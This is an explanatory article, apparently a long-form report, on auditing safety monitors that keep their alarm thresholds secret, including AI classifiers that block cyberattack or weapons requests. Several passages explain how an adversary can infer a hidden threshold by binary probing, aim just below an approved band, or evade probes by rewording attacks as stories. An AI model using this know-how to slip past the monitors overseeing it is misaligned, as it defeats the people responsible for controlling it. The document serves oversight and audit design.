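# Auditing Safety Monitors Whose Alarm Thresholds Are Secret

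## What a safety monitor's threshold does and what an audit of it must establish

A safety monitor scores events and raises an alarm, or blocks an action, when a score is high enough. Banks run such monitors on card payments, airports on passengers, and AI companies on the requests that people send to their models. The threshold is the lowest score at which the monitor raises an alarm. The operator, who runs the monitor and sets the threshold, often keeps it secret because someone who knew it could plan a harmful act that scores just below it. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the operator chose the threshold well or still uses it. An auditor, an independent party who checks the monitor on behalf of others, must establish both, even though few people may see the number. Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, raise the same problem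 if they fire only above some level of confidence.

### Scores and the two kinds of error

A safety monitor gives each event a score, a single number for how suspicious the event looks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor at Google DeepMind. A small classifier reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt, and scores how likely the prompt is to be a request for help with a cyberattack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model answers.

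No score perfectly separates harmful cases from harmless ones. A student who asks how a famous data breach worked writes something very like what an attacker would write. So the monitor makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better score.

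Take an invented monitor that scores events from 1 to 100. Its operator has secretly set the threshold at 62. The responsible authority has approved any threshold from 55 to 65, which is the approved band, and it requires at most 5% misses and at most 1% false alarms. Suppose that the authority tested the monitor on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless cases before it approved the band, and got these results:

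| Threshold | Harmful cases missed (of 1,000) | Harmless cases that raised an alarm (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 (1%) | 210 (2.1%) |
| 55 | 20 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| 62 | 40 (4%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 65 | 50 (5%) | 25 (0.25%) |
| 70 | 90 (9%) | 10 (0.1%) |

The two requirements set the limits of the band. With a threshold below 55, the monitor raises too many false alarms, and with one above 65, it misses too much.

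Small differences in these rates matter when most events are harmless. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models used as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts at its target false alarm rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750.

One common way to choose a threshold is to consider only false alarms. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets a 1% false alarm rate for detectors of machine-written text by placing the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of human-written abstracts. This procedure doesn't use machine-written abstracts, so it doesn't control the miss rate. An operator who wants the threshold to reflect the harm from each kind of error needs a different rule.

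### Where the threshold should sit

Suppose for the moment that the score is a calibrated probability $p$, so that among all events with $p = 0.2$ one in five really is harmful. Let a false alarm cost $c_{FA}$ and a miss cost $c_{miss}$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$. Silence is a mistake with probability $p$, and its expected cost is $p\,c_{miss}$. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever the alarm is no more expensive than silence:

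$$(1-p)\,c_{FA} \le p\,c_{miss} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/(1+99), or 0.01. At that probability, both options have an expected loss equal to 0.99 of a false alarm. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm even on events that are 99% likely to be innocent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general form of the rule and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The threshold is higher when false alarms are the worse error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calculates a threshold of 0.8 for a false alarm four times as bad as a miss.

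The rule depends on calibration. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that an operator who has only a calibrated score can do no better than apply the rule directly to that score. Many raw scores are not calibrated, and a score of 62 in the invented monitor does not mean a 62% chance of harm. For one family of classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the target probability. If about one in a hundred events that score 62 turns out to be harmful, 62 is about the right threshold for an operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

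How common harm is also matters. Over many events, the average cost per event is

$$c_{miss}\,\pi\,P_{miss} + c_{FA}\,(1-\pi)\,P_{FA}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of events that are harmful and the two $P$s are the error rates. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021) uses this formula for systems that recognise voices. Put the invented monitor to work on 100,000 events of which 200 are harmful, and count costs in false alarms. At 62 it misses 8 harmful events and raises 399 false alarms, for a total of 1,191. At 55 the total is 1,394, and at 65 about 1,240, so 62 looks like a sensible choice. Now let harm become five times as common while both error rates stay put. The total at 62 rises to 4,356, against 2,970 at 55. The old threshold has become a poor one although nobody touched it and it still meets both requirements.

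The same arithmetic explains how Kramár and colleagues weighted errors when setting their threshold. They gave the false alarm rate a weight of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks, and they gave the miss rate a weight of 5. This doesn't mean they think a false alarm is worse than a missed attack, because the weights apply to rates, and when harm is rare a percentage point of false alarms covers far more events than a percentage point of misses. In the invented monitor, with 200 harmful events in 100,000, one point of false alarms is 998 events and one point of misses is 2. Even if each miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, the point of false alarms counts about five times as much as the point of misses. An auditor who reads only the weights could easily misjudge the operator's priorities.

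### Who may know what

Besides the operator and the auditor, there is the adversary, who is anyone who gains from keeping a harmful act below the threshold. The operator knows the threshold of 62, the program that computes the scores, and the events themselves. The auditor must know the requirement and the approved band, but does not always need to know the threshold. Audit methods differ mainly in whether the auditor learns it. The adversary should learn neither the threshold nor enough to estimate it. It is less clear whether the band can be public, since anyone who has read it knows that a score of 54 will not raise an alarm.

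These roles can overlap or conflict. Human reviewers cost money, so an operator has a reason to quietly raise the threshold and receive fewer alarms. An adversary can sign up as an ordinary customer and can read whatever an auditor publishes.

Real operators already sort readers in roughly this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), withholding information that could help attackers, among other things. The public version mentions a target false alarm rate for the classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction but gives no figure. In July 2026, Anthropic updated its scaling policy to require that its public risk reports mark where it had removed material, and to provide for outside reviewers to read unredacted sections.

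OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT shows that serious consequences can depend on a setting outsiders cannot see. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company's automated systems flag accounts, which trained staff then review. In June 2025 these systems detected an account whose owner, according to Canadian police, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found planning credible and imminent enough to meet the threshold for referral. She added that OpenAI would refer the account under its revised criteria. The account had met the automated detector's threshold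 but not the standard that reviewers applied afterwards. O'Leary promised to reassess the automated thresholds periodically but did not disclose them.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, cite a notice from the US Transportation Security Administration about a computer system that analyses passenger data. The agency uses the results to decide who gets expedited, standard or enhanced screening. The passage they quote names these three levels but gives no cut-offs between them. Kroll and colleagues accept that the choice of whom to pull aside may have to stay partly opaque so that terrorists cannot game it.

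### Four claims inside "the threshold is correct"

An operator who assures the public that "the threshold is correct" may mean any of four things:

1. The threshold in use is the approved one.
2. It achieves the required error rates.
3. It applies to every case alike.
4. It has not changed since approval.

Any one of these four can fail while the other three hold, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

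A monitor's error rates can change even if its threshold doesn't. Suppose the invented monitor's threshold has been 62 for everybody since approval, but attackers have learned to word their requests so that they score lower, and 12% of harmful cases now get through. An auditor who only checks that the threshold is within the band will find nothing wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that error rates at one fixed threshold also vary widely with the type of input. The classifier they selected for further experiments raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but on 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 3.03% of attacks buried in very long prompts and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Under a standard that allows 5% missed attacks and 1% false alarms, it would pass on ordinary prompts and long attacks but fail badly on the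 stories. A required error rate therefore means little unless the standard also specifies the cases on which the auditor should measure it.

Honest operators can also get the measurement wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, re-examines a published false alarm rate of 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5. A direct count gives 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or about 0.015, so the published rate was more than thirty times too high. The error came from the published code, which interpolated between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting the false alarms at the threshold in use.

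Good error rates do not show that the operator uses an approved threshold. Suppose the operator set the monitor's threshold to 67 before the authority approved the band, and never changed it. This year's attackers are clumsy, so their requests score higher than the authority's test cases did, and the monitor misses only 4% of them. An auditor who measured only outcomes would pass the operator, even though 67 is outside the approved band and the monitor would miss more requests from more careful attackers.

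Exemptions are harder to spot. Suppose the operator runs the monitor at the approved threshold of 62 but switches off the alarm for a few favoured accounts, which produce 1% of all harmful cases. The monitor misses all of those cases and 4% of the rest, so the overall miss rate is 4.96%, just inside the limit. An audit that checked only the threshold and the average miss rate would find nothing wrong, even though the exempt accounts could do as they liked without triggering an alarm. Exemptions can also be legitimate. Anthropic openly lets some customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, after vetting them by hand, where their legitimate business requires it. An auditor would want to know whether the exemptions in force are the ones the authority agreed to.

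An audit must also cover changes over time. Suppose the operator raises the threshold from 62 to 70 during a busy week and puts it back before the auditor arrives. The monitor misses 9% of harmful cases that week, but the average for the year is about 4.1%, and an inspection on any other day finds 62. Operators have good reasons to make some changes. Anthropic, for example, reports that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days to fix a newly found vulnerability. The audit should therefore allow approved changes and establish that there were no others. It must check the scoring program as well as the threshold, because if the operator retrains that program, 62 on the new scale may correspond to 50 or 70 on the old one. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their classifiers from 100 random starting points and found that performance could vary substantially, even with the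 same design and data.

Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean that an authority fixed and recorded its rule in advance and then applied the same rule in each case, so that anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce the decision. They state that a rule can meet this condition and still be bad policy. For a monitor's threshold, approval, equal application and constancy are matters of procedure, but procedural evidence cannot establish the error rates, which are a matter of results.

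### Publication or the operator's word

Publishing the threshold along with the scoring program would be the simplest way to let people check all this. Anyone could then compare 62 with the band, run test cases and count the errors. The adversary could run test cases too, and would reword a request until it scored 61. Kroll and colleagues point out that if the public knows which signs in a tax return an agency treats as marks of fraud, cheats will avoid those signs and the signs will stop predicting fraud. Publication would not fully reassure honest people either, since someone singled out for a search can still wonder whether the officials followed the published rule in their case.

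Keeping the threshold secret denies an adversary an easy way to evade the monitor, though how much protection this gives in practice is a separate question. It also means that everyone else has to trust the operator. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police may well be true, but a reader of her letter cannot test it or learn whether the automated thresholds have changed since. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system can stay secret and still provide proof that every decision followed the same rule, recorded beforehand, if its designers build it with that proof in mind.

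## What secrecy protects and how much an audit result reveals

Spanish firms know exactly where one monitoring threshold is. Since 1995, a Large Taxpayers Unit within the tax authority has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Tax rates and paperwork are the same above and below the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and they are on average better qualified. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses this threshold to measure how firms respond when they know where closer scrutiny begins.

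### What people do when they know the threshold

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million in the years 1995 to 2007. They counted the firms in narrow revenue brackets. To estimate what the counts would have been without the unit, they fitted a smooth curve to the brackets away from €6 million and extended it across the middle. The actual counts exceed the curve just below €6 million and fall short of it just above €6 million. From the size of the excess, they calculated that firms in this range cut their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. That average includes firms that did not react; those that did react cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

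Much of this seems to have happened only on paper. If the firms below the line had simply produced less, both materials and wages should have jumped as a share of revenue at the line. The wage share did jump, but the materials share fell sharply, which suggests that firms below the line were also misreporting their costs. Firms did not cluster in response to a tax break that gave small firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, so they apparently wanted to avoid the scrutiny.

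This is good evidence that some people will stay just below a known monitoring threshold, although many firms still reported revenue just above €6 million. It is weaker evidence for secrecy, because the study did not compare the known threshold with a hidden one. A revenue threshold would also be hard to keep secret, since firms would presumably notice which tax office was writing to them. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez recommend extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms, which would lower the threshold but keep it public.

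Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, use English hospitals to argue for hiding the rule itself. The National Health Service tied hospital funding to performance measures, and many hospitals reorganised themselves to score well. At the Mid Staffordshire trust, financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Henzinger and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They offer a protocol for checking a system against a rule that the system's owner never sees. The hospital example is an illustration, without measurements like the Spanish ones. Hiding the target may keep managers from distorting care to meet it, but it also keeps them from setting out to improve what the authority is measuring.

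### The argument in law

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request the records of federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 7(E) allows an agency to withhold guidelines for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The agency need not show that anyone would actually evade the law. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the chance of a reasonably expected risk was enough, and let the tax authority withhold its guidelines for settling disputes over a type of tax shelter.

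The exemption keeps a guideline from the public, but a judge may still read the withheld record in private to decide whether the agency was entitled to withhold it. The exemption applies only to federal agencies' law enforcement records. A private company that runs a monitor doesn't need it, since the Act gives nobody a right to the company's records.

### Why a threshold makes a poor key

The classic objection to this kind of secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. Security engineers have since applied the principle far beyond ciphers. A secret design tends to leak and is hard to replace once it has, and outsiders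 who might find its flaws can't examine it.

An operator could try to follow the principle by publishing how the monitor works and treating the threshold as the key. For monitors built by machine learning, publishing the source code would give away less than one might expect. As Kroll and colleagues point out, such code shows the learning method but not the rule that the system derived from its data. (For the same reason it tells the public very little.)

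But a threshold works poorly as a key. A modern encryption key is typically one of at least $2^{128}$ possibilities, and a nearly correct guess is useless. The invented monitor has only 100 possible thresholds, and an adversary doesn't have to guess the right one: an act that scores 40 escapes every threshold from 41 upwards. A threshold is also harder to replace than a key, because any random key will do but only the 11 thresholds from 55 to 65 are approved. An operator who moves away from 62 for secrecy gets more misses or more false alarms. So a hidden threshold can only be an extra obstacle, and most of the protection has to come from how hard it is to do real harm while scoring low.

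### When hiding the rule backfires

Secrecy can even hurt the operator. The evidence for this comes from research on strategic classification, which studies decisions about people who can change how they appear to the decision-maker at some cost to themselves. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

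where $f$ is the rule in use and $\hat f$ is the rule as people estimate it. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their estimate, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish.

A bank that expects loan applicants to polish their applications sets a higher bar than it otherwise would, so some creditworthy applicants also have to polish theirs to get over it. If the bar is secret, some of them do too little and the bank turns away good customers. Small errors in applicants' estimates of the bar can have large effects, because those who make an effort all aim just over it, and everyone who aims slightly too low fails.

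Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan records from the online lender Prosper. Each simulated applicant estimated the bank's rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and with samples of 4,096 it still lowered it by about 4. In other cases, secrecy can make the bank more accurate.

Secrecy creates a further problem when the rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as applicants study the cut-off scores that universities published in past years. They prove that in the worst case hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes, in some cases by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ lies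 between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer people remember old rules. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the decision-maker makes ten times as many mistakes. This result applies to a decision-maker who is still learning which rule to use. In the same model, one who already had the ideal rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or not people could see it.

Whether any of this applies to a safety monitor depends on which error matters more. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) treat the two errors separately. In their model, people can raise their apparent score with effort proportional to the increase, and they share a belief about where the pass mark might be. The real pass mark is one of the values they consider possible and is no lower than the score that actually separates qualified from unqualified people. The paper proves that hiding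 the pass mark never lets through more unqualified people than publishing it, and that no policy rejects fewer qualified people than publishing it in full. For a monitor, passing an unqualified person corresponds to a miss and failing a qualified person to a false alarm, so secrecy favours a low miss rate and disclosure a low false alarm rate.

A bank has many honest applicants who need to know what it requires, so the case for disclosure is strong. Most people who use an AI model never think about the threshold of its cyberattack monitor, and those who would study it closely include the attackers the monitor is meant to stop. If a missed attack also does far more harm than a false alarm, secrecy is reasonable. The case for secrecy weakens when honest people, such as security researchers, have to adapt to the rule to avoid false alarms, or when outsiders can work out the rule anyway. Ghalme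 and colleagues mention a German project that collected volunteers' data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency.

A small disclosure can also remove the benefit of secrecy. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people who score at least 1.9 are qualified. The pass mark is 2, and people will make up a gap of almost one point to pass. If they know the mark, everyone from 1 upwards reaches it and 45% of all decisions are wrong. If they instead think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, unqualified people go no further than 1.8 and fail. Qualified people are already so close to 2 that they go on to reach it, and every decision is correct. This works only because people's best guess is wrong. If an auditor truthfully announced that the mark was above 1.8, people could work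 out that it was 2, and 45% of decisions would be wrong again.

### Random thresholds

An operator can also create uncertainty without keeping a secret. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider a decision-maker who publishes a probability of passing for each score. If the probability rises slowly enough, each extra point takes more effort than it is worth, so nobody manipulates their score. In some of their examples, such a rule is more accurate than any fixed threshold. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a random rule may pick the same fixed rule every time. They also prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules that require different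 manipulations.

For a monitor with a single score, randomness gives less protection than this suggests. Suppose the invented monitor drew a new threshold for every event, with each whole number from 55 to 65 equally likely. An act that scores 60 would escape 5 times in 11, when the draw was 61 or higher, but an act that scores 54 would always escape. The random threshold would therefore deter only adversaries who find it too hard to get down to 54. Its advantage over a fixed secret threshold is that there is no single number to discover.

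Choosing the threshold at random also makes errors worse when nobody is manipulating anything. In the earlier example with 200 harmful events in 100,000, a threshold of 62 produced errors equivalent to 1,191 false alarms. Picking 55 or 65 by coin toss would raise the average to about 1,317.

Braverman and Garg see two obstacles to using random rules. First, the law may require that identical cases get identical outcomes. Second, once people have stopped manipulating their scores, the decision-maker can gain accuracy by quietly switching to a different rule, so the published rule will last only if something binds the decision-maker to it. An operator who replaced a secret threshold with a random one would therefore still need an auditor to check that the draws were genuine.

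### Counting what an audit gives away

If the operator keeps a fixed threshold secret, every audit result that becomes public is a clue to it. Audit leakage is what an outsider can infer about the threshold from these results.

Suppose outsiders have no idea which of the 100 thresholds is in use, but can find out whether an event with a known score raises an alarm. If an event that scores 50 raises no alarm, the threshold must be between 51 and 100, and the best next question splits those 50 values in half. With a threshold of 62, questions about the scores 50, 75, 62, 56, 59, 60 and 61 reduce the candidates from 100 to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. $n$ yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ possibilities. Six answers can distinguish only 64, too few for 100 candidates, but seven can distinguish 128, so seven well-chosen questions are always enough.

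An audit that only reports whether the threshold lies in the approved band gives a single answer. To measure how much that answer reveals, information theory assigns $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to an outcome that had probability $p$, so an outcome that halves the candidates carries one bit. If all 100 thresholds are equally likely, a pass for the band from 55 to 65 has probability 11/100 and carries

$$\log_2\frac{100}{11}\approx 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

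It rules out 89 of the 100 candidates. A fail has probability 89/100, rules out only 11 candidates and carries about 0.17 bits. The average over both outcomes is

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is never more than one bit and reaches one bit only at $p = 1/2$. For this band, it is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5 bits. So a pass/fail result can carry at most one bit on average and still reveal more than three bits when the less likely outcome occurs. Operators hope for a pass, which here is the outcome that reveals more.

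| What outsiders learn | Thresholds still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fail for the band 55–65 | 89 | 0.17 bits |
| Pass for the band 55–65 | 11 | 3.2 bits |
| Pass for 55–65, then for a revised band of 60–70, with the same threshold | 6 | 4.1 bits |
| The exact threshold | 1 | 6.6 bits |

These figures depend on what outsiders believed beforehand. Few people would consider all 100 thresholds equally likely once they had seen the band, because they would expect most operators to comply. If they already thought there was a 90% chance that the threshold was in the band, a pass would add only $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits. Nearly all the leakage would then have come from publishing the band.

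### Reporting less without auditing less

The simplest way to protect a secret threshold is to limit how many answers the auditor publishes. The auditor can still run any number of tests in private. With 100 equally likely thresholds, $n$ published yes/no answers leave an average of at least $100/2^n$ candidates, which is 25 after two answers, 12.5 after three, and about 1.6 after six. The limit has to cover every audit for as long as the threshold stays the same, because outsiders can combine reports from different years and auditors.

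How strict the limit should be depends on what the adversary can learn elsewhere. A customer who sees the monitor block a request gets a yes/no answer, but usually not the score, so a block reveals less than the questions above. If customers can see blocks and try as often as they like, a very cautious audit report protects little. But the report may be one of the few clues available if alarms are silent, as when OpenAI's systems flag an account for staff to review.

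Auditors should also publish aggregates rather than results for individual cases, since a list of cases with their scores and outcomes would show almost exactly where alarms begin. But an aggregate can reveal just as much if it is too precise. In the authority's tests, the invented monitor missed 40 of 1,000 harmful cases at a threshold of 62, and a different number at every other threshold in the table. If an audit report said that the monitor had missed exactly 40 of the same cases, anyone with the table would know that the threshold was 62. It is safer to report only that the miss rate was at most 5% and the false alarm rate at most 1%. A reader with the table could still infer from those limits that the threshold was between 55 and 65, so the test results need protection too.

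Delaying publication helps only if the operator changes the threshold in the meantime. If the threshold is still in use, a report published a year late reveals as much as a prompt one. Even an outdated threshold can help someone guess its replacement if the two are likely to be close. Delay also means that the public hears about a failure later. An auditor can reduce the resulting harm by telling the authority at once and delaying only the public report.

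The approved band needs protection because it narrows the list of candidate thresholds, and also because an adversary who knows the band may not need the exact threshold. Cohen and colleagues analyze how people behave when they know only that the pass mark lies in some interval and consider every value in it equally likely. If crossing the whole interval takes at least as much effort as passing is worth, nobody moves. If it takes less, everyone who can reach the safe end with a worthwhile amount of effort goes all the way there. For a monitor with a public band from 55 to 65, the safe end is a score of 54. A wide band may put off an adversary with little to gain, but one with a great deal to gain will make the effort to move the extra points and can treat the band as a published threshold of 55.

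If the band is confidential, the public can't judge whether the authority chose it well. The authority can partly compensate by publishing the error rates it requires. People can then see how much protection to expect, but they can work out the band only if they also know how the monitor's error rates vary with its threshold.

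## Auditors who are allowed to see the threshold

Someone outside the operator's organisation has to compare the threshold with the approved band, even if the band is confidential. The oldest way to do this is to show the threshold to a person whom both the operator and the public have reason to trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share secrets this way with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire.

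### How the audit works

The invented monitor has a secret threshold of 62 and an approved band from 55 to 65. Before the auditors see any numbers, the authority checks whether they own shares in the operator, sell it other services or recently worked for it, and whether they can keep information secure. The auditors then sign a nondisclosure agreement. If the operator vetted its own auditors, it could reject difficult ones and give security as the reason.

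The auditors work on the operator's computers, in a room on its premises, and take out only notes that someone has cleared. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an operator could show some material to only part of the audit team. Such rooms protect a large file, such as a language model, better than they protect a threshold, because an auditor can remember a number like 62.

In the room, the auditors read the threshold from the running system instead of from a document prepared by the operator. They check every server, since one may still have old settings. To check that no one has altered the scoring program, they compute its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash that the authority recorded at approval. Then they review the change log and the list of exempt accounts.

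Next, they re-run past cases. Suppose the operator raised the threshold to 70 for one busy week without recording it in the change log. The monitor handled 100,000 events that week, 200 of them harmful. If the authority's test results still hold, about 299 harmless events and 10 harmful ones scored between 62 and 69 and raised no alarm. If the auditors re-run the whole week through the approved program, they will find about 309 events that should have raised an alarm and didn't. If they re-run only 1,000 events chosen at random, they can expect to find about three. Re-running cases also exposes secret exemptions, because an exempt account will have high scores and no alarms.

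All of this assumes that the records are genuine. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. Logs that the audited company controls get a 1, no matter how much access the auditor has to them. An operator willing to hide a threshold change may also be willing to delete the 309 events.

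Finally, the auditors write a full report for the authority that includes the threshold, the error rates and every exemption. The public gets a shorter report, which might state only that the threshold was in the approved band all year and that the monitor met its required error rates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same split, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

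The main advantage of this method is that auditors can check all four claims contained in "the threshold is correct" in one visit. They can also ask about anything that looks odd.

### Equipment that nobody rechecked

Airport screening shows why a single check before deployment is not enough. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) classifies the detection standards for its screening machines. Each standard lists the items a type of machine must detect, how often it must detect them and how often it may raise a false alarm. For explosives, it also gives the smallest amount the machine must detect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read approved standards and interviewed the officials responsible. *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO's public report, describes the standards without giving the required rates.

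A government laboratory tests each new type of machine against the requirements before the TSA buys it. GAO found that the TSA had no process for repeating this test once the machines were in airports. Officials cited regular calibration. For one type of baggage scanner, this means running a kit of items with known densities through the machine and checking that they appear correctly on the screen. This shows that the scanner is working, but a scanner could pass and still miss explosives it is supposed to detect.

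In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security sent a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners from airports to a laboratory for testing. Some no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One trace detector's detection rate was much lower than required. Officials blamed poor maintenance and tightened the maintenance rules, but GAO noted that they could not tell how well the new rules worked without testing the machines again.

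Reading a threshold of 62 from a running system is closer to calibration than to the laboratory test, because a monitor with the right setting can still have the wrong miss rate.

Retesting has proved difficult. The TSA can't use live explosives in a terminal, and it considers it unfeasible to move large installed machines to a laboratory. Its policy now calls for reviews every two to three years, which measure things like image quality rather than detection itself. More than six years after its report, GAO still listed its recommendation to put such reviews into practice as only partly addressed. Safety monitors that run as software are easier to retest, since an auditor can feed them dangerous examples without putting anyone at risk.

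### Cases on both sides of the line

Banks have a routine for testing their alert thresholds. Their monitoring systems raise an alert when, for example, a customer's cash deposits in one month exceed a set amount. US law requires banks to arrange independent testing of their anti-money-laundering programmes. New York's Part 504 rule, in force since 2017, also requires the banks it covers to keep checking whether their thresholds are still relevant.

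In a common test, people who know the threshold draw one sample of cases just above it, which raised alerts, and another of cases just below it, which did not. Investigators then examine every case as if it had raised an alert. If hardly any of the cases above the threshold are suspicious, the threshold is probably too low and investigators are wasting time. If many of the cases below it are suspicious, it is probably too high.

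Testers can use the test to check whether a threshold still follows the earlier rule that, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, about 1% of events scoring at the threshold should be harmful. Suppose 200 of 100,000 events are harmful. The invented monitor scores about 4 harmful and 599 harmless events between 55 and 61, so 0.7% of the events in that range are harmful. Between 62 and 64, it scores about 2 harmful and 150 harmless events, so 1.3% are harmful. The share passes 1% at around 62, so a threshold of 62 is about right. If harm becomes five times as common, 3.3% of the events scoring between 55 and 61 are harmful, and the testers should recommend a lower threshold.

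The test samples only activity just under the threshold, so it will miss a money launderer whose deposits look completely ordinary and fall well below it. The results also depend on the investigators' judgement, since a bank seldom learns for certain what a customer was doing. The testers may be the bank's own employees, as long as they are independent of the programme they test.

### Who reads the full report

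EU law includes the division between full and public reports. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

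The platform has to publish the audit report, but it may first remove confidential information and anything that could create significant vulnerabilities in its service, undermine public security or harm users. A fraud filter's threshold might well qualify. The platform sends the complete version to the European Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for each removal, so a public body can challenge what it hid.

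The Act also tries to keep the auditors independent. They must not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after it. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

### What AI developers show to outsiders

Auditors' access at AI developers has depended mostly on voluntary agreements. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had let testers from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, see its classifiers' scores directly. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI names the same two bodies among its outside testers. Anyone who sees both the scores and what gets blocked can soon work out the threshold, so an operator should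 vet such testers as carefully as people who are shown the threshold itself.

Evaluators outside government have mainly read unpublished documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. For this review, METR (2025) had an unredacted draft of an internal critique and the answers to a checklist of assumptions, which it could not publish at the time. For a later sabotage report, METR (2026) read the full text and also assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's word. These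 reviews examined the developer's arguments about risk, which is a weaker check on a monitor than reading its live setting.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for such differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. The paper puts the best current practice at level 1. It recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor who accepts a document stating that the threshold is 62 would be near the bottom of this scale, while one who could prove that the audited system was the same one that serves customers would be near the top.

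### Evaluators inside the company

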